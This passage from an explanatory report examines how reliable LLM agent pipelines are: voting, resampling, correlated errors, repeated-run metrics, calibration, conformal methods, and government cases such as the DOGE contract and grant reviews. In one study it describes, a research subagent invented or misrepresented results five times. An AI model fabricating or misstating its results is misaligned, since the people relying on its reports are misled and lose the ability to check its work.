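The 2025 and 2026 studies described earlier suggest that models correct themselves much better when something other than their own judgement exposes the error. Tests and error messages helped Rahman and colleagues' software agents recover from most first mistakes, whereas DS-STAR's built-in model reviews missed many silent errors.

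Results for the SciNav agent are more encouraging. It starts with five different plans and writes a program for each. It debugs any that crash, compares candidates in pairs, and asks the model to improve the most promising ones. On a set of tasks that at least one agent had already solved, adding the improvement step raised the success rate from 45.2% to 57.1%.

That gain is probably overstated. The percentages correspond to 19 and 24 successes on 42 tasks (although the paper gives the number of tasks as 40), so the improvement is about five tasks. The version with the improvement step also started with more correct programs, an average of 1.17 per task compared with 0.98. The agent writes these programs before it improves anything, so that difference must be due to chance.

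On the whole benchmark, the full SciNav agent beat simple debugging by three percentage points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by one with DeepSeek-R1. With Claude, it cost about 13 times as much per task. More of its final programs were correct (25.5% compared with 22.5%), but fewer of them ran (72.5% compared with 84.3%). SciNav had fewer attempts to fix crashes. A developer who judged the two agents by whether their programs ran would have chosen the one that produced fewer correct programs.

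### Picking the right candidate

An agent that writes five programs and has to choose one can fail because it chooses badly or because none of the five is good. Zhang and Sun examined a sample of SciNav's failures to find out which had happened. They report a sample of 20 tasks, but their percentages fit a sample of 19.

| What happened | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| No program ran | 15.8% |
| Some programs ran, but none was right | 68.4% |
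| The agent wrote a right program but chose another | 15.8% |

Zhang and Sun conclude that SciNav is generally good at recognising a correct program. Their figures don't really support this, because in 84% of the failures there was no correct program to recognise. A fairer measure counts only the tasks for which SciNav had written a correct program. If the sample of failures came from the GPT-4o runs in which SciNav succeeded 18.6% of the time, it had a correct program but chose a wrong one on about 13% of all tasks (15.8% of the 81.4% that failed). It therefore chose correctly in roughly 59% of the cases where it could have. This estimate depends on only three bad choices, so it could easily be far off, but it suggests that selection could be much better.

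Zhang and Sun also compared ways of choosing which candidate programs to develop. The success rate was 15.2% when they picked at random, 16.2% when the model scored each program, and 18.6% when it compared programs in pairs. Giving the model a marking guide based on the correct solution raised the rate only to 21.1%. Better selection would therefore help, but it can't make up for a model's failure to write a correct program.

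Another approach is to generate answers one at a time until a check accepts one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that with a perfect check, a developer could keep trying until the model got the answer right. For code and reasoning, however, developers usually have only imperfect checks, such as unit tests or a judging model, which accept some wrong answers.

Suppose each attempt is right with probability $p$, the check accepts every right answer, and it also accepts a share $f$ of wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

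$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts make the check more likely to accept something, but they don't make the accepted answer to a given task more likely to be right. With $p$ at 80% and $f$ at 20%, 95% of accepted answers are right. If $p$ is only 5%, the figure falls to 21%, because far more of the answers checked are wrong than right.

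This causes a problem when an agent has both easy and hard tasks. Suppose half have a $p$ of 80% and half a $p$ of 5%.

| | One attempt | Attempts until accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a right answer delivered | 42.5% | 58% |
| Tasks with a wrong answer delivered | 11.5% | 42% |
| Tasks with nothing delivered | 46% | 0% |
| Share of delivered answers that are right | 79% | 58% |

Unlimited attempts produce more right answers, so the agent does better on a benchmark that scores a wrong answer the same as no answer. But they also nearly quadruple the number of wrong answers that reach the user. The county would be better off if the agent stopped after a few failed attempts and reported that it couldn't do the task.

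### How voting works

Instead of relying on a check, the county could ask for several answers and take the most common one. If three attempts are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.9^3 + 3(0.9^2)(0.1) = 97.2\%$$

Now suppose half of the errors are shared. In 5% of cases, every attempt makes the same mistake, perhaps because the question is ambiguous. In the other 95%, each attempt fails independently with a probability of about 5.3%, so each attempt is still right 90% of the time overall. A vote removes most of the independent errors but none of the shared ones.

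| Number of attempts | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 95% |

If half of the errors are shared between attempts, voting over more than five attempts adds almost no accuracy. The extra votes also make the result look more certain than it is, because when all the attempts share a mistake, the county sees a unanimous vote for the wrong answer.

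Voting on each step can also work better than voting on the final result. If the county ran its whole six-step analysis three times, with a 73% chance of success each time, a majority of the runs would be right 82% of the time. If it took three votes on each step and passed on only the winner, the chance of getting all six steps right would be 94%. Voting at each step can discard a bad join before it spoils the estimate, whereas in a vote on final results, one bad step wastes the whole run. Both figures assume independent errors, so real ones would be lower.

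### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied MAKER, a system that uses step-by-step voting, to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves (Cognizant, *Shattering the Illusion*, 2025). An agent that made one mistake in 1,000 moves would make more than 1,000 mistakes on average.

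MAKER gives each move to a separate agent. The agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the positions of the disks, and returns the next move and the new positions. It never sees the rest of the history, so a long record of earlier moves can't mislead it. In principle an agent could handle several moves at once, but then two agents' votes would count for the same answer only if their whole sequences matched. With an error rate of 1% per move, each usable vote would take about 2.7 times as much computation per move if an agent handled 100 moves, and about 23,000 times as much if it handled 1,000.

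The voting rule is "first to ahead by $k$". The system keeps asking for answers until one has $k$ more votes than any other. Suppose there is only one wrong alternative, which is the worst case because wrong votes then can't split. Every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has a mirror image in which the wrong one wins, with all the votes swapped. The winning sequence contains $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as probable as its mirror image. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

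$$P(\text{step right}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The chance of a perfect run is this per-step probability raised to the power of the number of steps. The table shows the lead needed to make that chance 95%.

| Error rate per vote | Lead needed, 1,000 steps | Lead needed, 1,048,575 steps | Average votes per step, longer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 3 | 4 | 4.1 |
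| 10% | 5 | 8 | 10 |

Making the task about 1,000 times longer adds only one to three votes to the required lead. The lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. Under the product rule, by contrast, a longer task soon has almost no chance of success.

Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. Another model, o3-mini, made fewer errors, but its higher price outweighed the savings from needing fewer votes. With a required lead of three, MAKER needed at least three answers per move, or more than three million model calls in total. It completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

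The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The error rate jumped from around one in 1,000 to about one in ten when answers exceeded about 700 tokens. Few answers were that long, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. The main benefit of discarding answers was that the first two votes were both wrong on fewer moves. When the system instead accepted long answers and tried to repair bad formatting, both votes were wrong far more often than they would have been if errors were independent.

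One move still needed 18 votes. The agents received each peg as a list of disks from bottom to top. Some read one peg in the wrong direction, so they thought disk 14 was on top when it was disk 2, and they moved disk 13 onto that peg. Some wrote disk 13 at the beginning of the list and others at the end, so the same misunderstanding produced two answers and split the wrong votes. The right answer won, and extra votes later confirmed its lead. But the case shows that even in a completely regular puzzle, a few steps can be much harder than the average rate suggests, for no obvious reason.

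The puzzle favours voting in several ways. All moves are equally simple, the positions of the disks contain everything an agent needs, and it is easy to check whether two answers match exactly. The researchers could measure the error rate in advance because they knew every correct move. They also gave the agents the strategy, so the experiment tested execution but not planning. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle perfectly, but their aim was to test how far language models could go.

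The county's join is a task for an ordinary program too. Labelling suits MAKER's method better, because each note is a small separate task with a few possible answers. But voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Suppose the word "scheduled" misleads the model so badly that it labels a certain kind of note correctly only 30% of the time. Voting until one label leads by three would make the labels for those notes more consistent but also more biased, reducing accuracy to 7%.

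### When the voters make the same mistake

In N-version programming, which software engineers first proposed in 1978, several teams write programs from the same specification, and a vote decides the output. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that the method's main drawback was cost, since $N$ versions cost about $N$ times as much as one. Language models have made programs so cheap that people have started experimenting with the method again.

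Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program.

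Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

Writing programs at different universities did little to prevent shared failures. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same test.

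Some of the shared mistakes came from the mathematics. A program can test whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because the computer kept only a limited number of digits. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not think the specification was to blame for these faults.

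They also suggest that compilers and tests may remove mistakes found in only one program more easily than mistakes that programmers share. If so, voting adds less to a well-tested pipeline than to an untested one, because the errors that survive testing tend to be ones the voters share.

The experiment has limits. It covered one small problem, most of the programmers were students with little work experience, and two programs that fail on the same test don't necessarily give the same wrong answer. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper concluded that voting may still improve reliability, but by less than the independence formula predicts. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical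 Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

Language models have more in common than those students did, since companies train them on overlapping text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

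| Leaderboard | Models | Expected agreement if wrong choices were random | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 13% | 42% |

On both the HELM and Hugging Face leaderboards, more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after controlling for whether they came from the same company. With other characteristics held equal, models from the same company agreed about two percentage points more often on HELM and seven points more on Hugging Face, so choosing a different supplier helped somewhat, but not dramatically.

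Models may also share errors for reasons other than shared training. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they guessed at random. If the answer key was wrong, two accurate models that chose the right answer would be counted as sharing an error, which could explain part of the higher agreement among accurate models. The questions had fixed options and most of the models are now old, so the exact figures don't apply to an agent that writes code. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that two models are independent just because different companies made them.

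The same overlap weakens reviewing models. Kim, Garg and colleagues used some models as judges, grading other models against the judges' own answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They also underestimated stronger models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong. If the county pays for a strong model to do the analysis and a cheaper, weaker one to review it, the reviewer may reject some of the strong model's correct work.

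Voters can also share a mistake because they all read the same faulty material, as in Yu and colleagues' experiments with planted errors. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that one odd phrase can't mislead every agent. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it can't help if the misleading phrase is in the data. A better check would use different evidence. When a patient arrives, hospitals often record whether the admission is an emergency, and the county could compare those codes with the model's labels, separately for visited and unvisited patients. Clerks also make coding mistakes, but they enter the codes before anyone writes the discharge note, so the nurse appointment mentioned in the note can't mislead them.

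## How often a whole pipeline is wrong, and how that can be known

The county could test every step of its analysis separately and still not know how often the final recommendation is wrong. Suppose its six success rates (99%, 97%, 90%, 97%, 92% and 95%) came from separate tests, and each step fails as often in the full analysis as it did in its test. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, the share of runs with an error is the sum of the failure rates, 30%. If the failures overlap as much as possible, it is only 10%. Multiplying the success rates, which assumes that the steps fail independently, gives an error in 27% of runs, but the tests are consistent with any figure from 10% to 30%.

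Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise engineers not to multiply component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently. They cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

The true rate can also fall outside the 10% to 30% range. Repairs can bring it below 10%, and it can exceed 30% if the steps work separately but not together. For example, Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. Each component seems to have done its job. To find such errors, somebody has to run the whole pipeline on questions with known answers and count the failures.

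### Succeeding every time

Many benchmarks test whole tasks, but an average score can hide large differences between tasks, as it did in METR's results for GPT-5. *Bank-World* (2026) had agents attempt each of 25 banking tasks eight times. In one setting, an Opus model passed six tasks every time, failed eight every time and had mixed results on the other 11. A bank that knew only the average score couldn't tell which group its own task would belong to.

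Researchers use two measures to summarise repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ do. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs from $n$. For an agent that succeeds in six of eight runs, pass@2 is 96% and pass^2 is 54%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formulas assume earlier attempts leave nothing behind that could affect later ones.

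Pass@k suits a developer who can reliably check the outputs and discard the failures. The county cannot tell which of several reports is right, so it needs the stricter measure. The table gives results from *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which ran each model eight times on financial-audit tasks.

| Model | Average success | Success in all eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% |
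| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same average, but GLM-5.2 got about one task in six right every time, while there was no task that Kimi K3 got right every time.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Software checked the final state of the company's database, including for changes the agent should not have made. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs on average. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all 20 runs on about 0.03% of tasks. It did so on 241 tasks (47.5%), and its average success rate on the rest was 36%. Across the benchmark, many failed runs ended cleanly after valid actions, so a user might not have noticed anything wrong.

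More attempts don't always help. GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of the 18 tasks in one category of *DMAIC-Bench*. Like a unanimous vote, 20 matching reports can still all be wrong.

### Four parts of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability separately from accuracy. It divides reliability into four properties, borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

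| Property | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar resources |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results |

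Outcome consistency is the easiest to calculate. If an agent succeeds in a share $s$ of its runs on a task, its score for that task is

$$(2s-1)^2$$

and its outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all the tasks.

A task's consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For example, suppose two agents each attempt three tasks five times. The first succeeds five times on one task, four times on another and never on the third. Its task scores are 1, 0.36 and 1, which average to a consistency of 0.79. The second succeeds three times on every task and has a consistency of 0.04. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the first agent is much more useful to somebody who can find out which tasks it handles well.

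With only five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 on this measure instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure. Rabanser and colleagues also corrected a mistake that readers found in the consistency calculation in an earlier preprint, so figures quoted from that version may be wrong.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The team left out 24 other τ-bench tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

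Accuracy rose substantially over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models still performed well when tools broke or data formats changed, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. This is a reason for the county to try several wordings of its question, as the perturbation checks described earlier do.

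Agents may have become much more useful even though they improved slowly on this index. The index excludes accuracy by design, and an agent becomes less consistent when it goes from always failing a task to succeeding half the time. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and it predates the newest models. It best supports the finding that the properties improve at different speeds, so a buyer can't infer one from another.

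Averaging the properties can hide a serious weakness, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports every measure separately and recommends that firms set minimum acceptable results before they run any tests. Setting them first would help the county too, since officials who have already seen a score may be tempted to decide it is good enough.

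### What 300 clean runs establish

Even a perfect test record leaves some doubt. If a pipeline fails with probability $p$ and its runs are independent, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs, all without failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
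|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Claude Opus 5's 20 successes in a row on a task are therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in seven. If one of the 300 runs fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and the county would need about 470 runs with only that one failure to bring the limit back to 1%.

The 95% means that a pipeline with a failure rate above 1% would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the pipeline has a failure rate of 1% or less. If the county changes its prompt after each failed test and repeats the same 300 cases until they all pass, the bound no longer holds, and the county would need 300 new cases.

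Several other things weaken the bound:

- Runs may share a cause of failure. Suppose the county runs its agent ten times on each of 30 datasets, and the agent gets each dataset either always right or always wrong. The 300 runs then contain only 30 independent tests, and the limit rises to 9.5%.
- Test cases may not represent the real work. If a tenth of future analyses use a new hospital record system that the test left out, and the agent fails on all of them, a 1% failure rate on the other cases becomes 10.9% overall.
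- The person or program grading the runs may miss errors. If the grader misses half of them, 300 apparently clean runs establish a limit of about 2%, not 1%.

Running the agent 300 times on the county's own records would show only how much its answer varies, because nobody knows the right answer for those records. To measure how often the agent is wrong, the county could run it on past programme evaluations with trustworthy results, or on simulated patients for whom the county has chosen the effect of the visits. Simulated records are easy to make but probably cleaner than real ones.

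Test evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues treat it as valid only for the exact system tested, so a change of model, data, tools or prompt means retesting the affected parts. A county that evaluates one programme a year on a rented model may never complete 300 comparable real analyses before the model changes. Most such users cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as 0.1%, and the 99% time horizons discussed earlier are too uncertain to replace the missing test evidence.

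### What stated confidence can tell the county

An agent that knew when it was likely to be wrong would be useful even with a high failure rate, because people could check the doubtful cases. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. Researchers usually group answers by stated confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. This average is called the expected calibration error. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence in 60 analyses and gets 45 (75%) right, and states 60% confidence in another 40 and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is nine points.

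An agent's confidence helps people choose which reports to check only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always gives 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better calibrated, but that discrimination improved only on τ-bench and not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

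*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can be calibrated at every step but miscalibrated over the whole run. If an agent is correctly 90% confident in each of ten steps, multiplying those probabilities gives a 35% chance that all ten are right, but the true chance could be anywhere from zero to 90%, depending on how often the errors occur in the same runs.

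Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that errors at different steps were related. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence late in the run. An agent that is ten points underconfident early and ten points overconfident later can look well calibrated on average, but the county would read its confidence only at the end.

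### What conformal methods can promise

Conformal prediction replaces a stated confidence with a guarantee based on cases whose answers are known. The county could apply it to the discharge notes like this:

1. A clinician labels 400 randomly chosen notes.
2. For each of these notes, a program calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the clinician's label.
3. The program sorts the 400 scores and takes the 361st smallest as its threshold (90% of 401, rounded up). Suppose this is 0.7.
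4. For each new note, the program keeps every label with a score of 0.7 or less, which means a model probability of at least 30%.

A note gets one label if the model assigns a 95% probability that it is unplanned. A note split 60% to 40% gets both, and the county can send it to the clinician. If the new note comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the order, so at least 90% of the time the right label is among those kept. This holds even for a poor model, but a poor model will often leave both labels.

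The 90% guarantee can hold even if 20% of the notes with a single label are wrong. This can happen when half the notes keep both labels, because those are automatically right. The guarantee is also an average over patients, so the results could be right for 95% of the unvisited patients, who make up four fifths of the total, but for only 70% of the visited ones. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains that an exact guarantee for each individual case is impossible with finite data unless one makes strong assumptions.

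The miss rates allowed at each step can add up, so six steps with a 5% miss rate each could miss the truth somewhere in up to 30% of runs. The actual rate may be much lower. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) reports tests of a two-tier system of models with a target miss rate of 10% and a worst-case limit of 20%. The miss rate met the target to within two percentage points on six of eight benchmarks, and was 12.4% and 13.0% on the other two.

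Another approach is to calibrate on finished outputs instead of steps. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves that a filter can remove claims from a response so that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, all the remaining claims are factual. A similar guarantee for the county's report would require many comparable reports that experts had already checked claim by claim.

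The county also cannot confirm afterwards that its own run was correct. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) points out that confirming this would require the true answer at every step, which nobody has when the system is in use. It recommends a separate rule based on something observable, such as asking for human help whenever more than one answer remains. A choice of estimand may have no true answer to calibrate against.

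### Grading a report statement by statement

When no answer key exists, experts can redo the work and judge the finished report. Edison Scientific, the company behind *BixBench3*, did this for Kosmos, its system for scientific research. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system wrote an average of 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers in runs of up to 12 hours. They took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked scientists to reproduce each one or look for support in the literature. The scientists did not see the code or papers behind the statements.

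| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% |
| Based on the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, or interpretation of results | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The percentages match 47 of 55 data statements, 23 of 28 literature statements and 11 of 19 syntheses. With only 19 syntheses, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 77%, and it should be wider because the statements come from just three reports. The company chose the reports itself and describes them as representative.

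Still, the pattern is bad for the county, because its recommendation is a synthesis. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable ones, and their evaluators found that it often overstated its claims. A typical account of one discovery contains 25 claims, and about five of them would be wrong at the average error rate. How much those errors matter depends on whether the conclusion relies on the claims that are wrong.

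The audit measured how accurate the statements were, not whether Kosmos had chosen the most useful analyses. A separate study, *When AI Does Science* (2025), tested three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology against baselines such as randomly chosen genes. A finding about the gene CDO1 remained significant, but a 12-gene signature was only modestly effective and missed the researchers' threshold for a discovery.

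### When the code works and the research fails

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when the data given to a model have changed. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to answer each question. The original authors then graded the agent's full papers as they would conference submissions.

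The agents did all the engineering themselves. They fixed crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and saved code that reproduced every result. In five cases a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and the lead agent caught all five. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning. The agents tested ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and abandoned the ideas too early when the results were poor. One agent tried a few ways to detect changed data and concluded that none could work, a conclusion the reviewer called "a huge leap". The reviewers also found the writing dense and the contribution small.

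More checking didn't fix the papers. Reviewing models identified many of the same faults, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the reviewing models recognised poor research or would have rejected any paper.

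Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw similar failures. This agent did use real data, but it spent its budget in just over two days, leaving little of it for writing.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents also had no option to report that they had failed to find an answer. The county's question is narrower than either of these, so its agent might do better. Two rejections are very weak evidence of the failure rate, since an agent that succeeded three times in four would still fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. The reviewers' reasons are better evidence than the count, because they identify faults that were present even though the code worked and the numbers could be reproduced.

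## Relying on such a pipeline for a consequential decision

Governments have already acted on the output of such pipelines without knowing how often it was wrong. In March 2025, a US government programmer used a language model to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) might cancel. The VA runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, and its contractors maintain medical equipment, analyse blood samples and provide internet access. Reporters later obtained the program and its results, so the case is unusually well documented.

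### The script that flagged veterans' contracts

An executive order of February 2025 gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) counted 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, joined the review on 17 March for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in June 2025 that Lavingia finished the first version of his script on his second day, using an AI model to help write the code.

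The script processed each contract twice. A model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value, then judged whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. The model was prompted to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, and to flag diversity programmes and services that VA staff could easily take over. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool 'Munching' Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* describes this as a ranking by distance from the patient, with bedside nurses at level 0.

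In both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. Experts who examined the prompts for ProPublica pointed out that OpenAI's models accept inputs more than 50 times as long. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it.

The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of more than $37 billion, although some were worth as little as $35,000. A list of the most common values would have exposed the error immediately. The script also could have taken the values from a public database instead of using a model.

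The model reached a verdict even when information was missing. For one contract, the first pass returned "not found" in every field, and the second marked the contract "munchable" because it had no evidence of essential care. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to reposition patients. A "could not classify" label, like the one suggested for the county's discharge notes, could have sent the contract to a person instead.

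Other mistakes came from the prompt. It didn't define core medical services, so the model flagged contracts for internet access as too far removed from patient care. The model also flagged more than 500 contracts because it judged that VA staff could do the work, although the VA had a hiring freeze. A better model might have made the same choices, because neither the prompt nor the first few pages of a contract explained what the hospitals needed.

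ProPublica found that the only clarifications Lavingia added to the script in response to past errors dealt with cases where it had flagged too few contracts. Correcting only that kind of error tends to make a script flag too many, so his revisions may have made it less balanced.

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia says he gave VA employees the list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, that they later corrected the wrong values, and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said contracting experts and senior staff took part in several reviews before each decision. But many VA employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived that year, staff who wanted to save a contract from DOGE sometimes had only a few hours to respond, and one email limited their justification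 to 255 characters.

ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research. The VA might have cancelled some of them without the script. The reporting doesn't give an overall error rate, which would require experts to label a random sample of the contracts. Lavingia said that he would never recommend running his code and following its output.

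### Humanities grants and a one-line prompt

A federal judge in New York ruled on a similar case in May 2026. The ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), describes how two other DOGE employees helped end more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million, in April 2025.

The endowment's staff had already rated its grants by how closely they related to subjects in the president's executive orders, such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One of the DOGE employees, Justin Fox, looked for more grants to end among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He sent ChatGPT short descriptions from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be a yes or no followed by an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and didn't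 know what definition ChatGPT used. He and his colleague never read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses. The words "relate at all" made a yes easy to justify. The prompt also required a yes or no before the explanation, which left no room to work through the evidence first. The explanation therefore may not be the reason for the verdict, even if it sounds like it.

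Similar grants also got different answers. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT flagged only two of the spreadsheet's 11 grants for heating and cooling equipment. It flagged one of the two because the museum had mentioned climate change. The difference may therefore reflect how applicants described their projects rather than chance, but wording is still a poor reason to fund one museum's equipment and not another's.

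McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the Constitution and that the DOGE officials had no legal authority to make them, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't have made them lawful. The government had argued that ChatGPT, not government officials, chose which grants to cut. According to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*, she rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". The endowment's acting chairman had wanted "a clean slate", so many of the grants might have ended without ChatGPT. The case is therefore better evidence about who is responsible for a model's output than about how much harm its errors caused.

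Invented sources are a simpler kind of failure. Readers can expose them by trying to look them up, but have no such check on how many readmissions the county's nurses prevented. In 2025, Deloitte reportedly refunded part of its fee to the Australian government for a report with non-existent sources and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, according to an opinion piece in Observer. South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 after critics found that at least six of its 67 sources were invented, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*.

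### The case for relying on a pipeline

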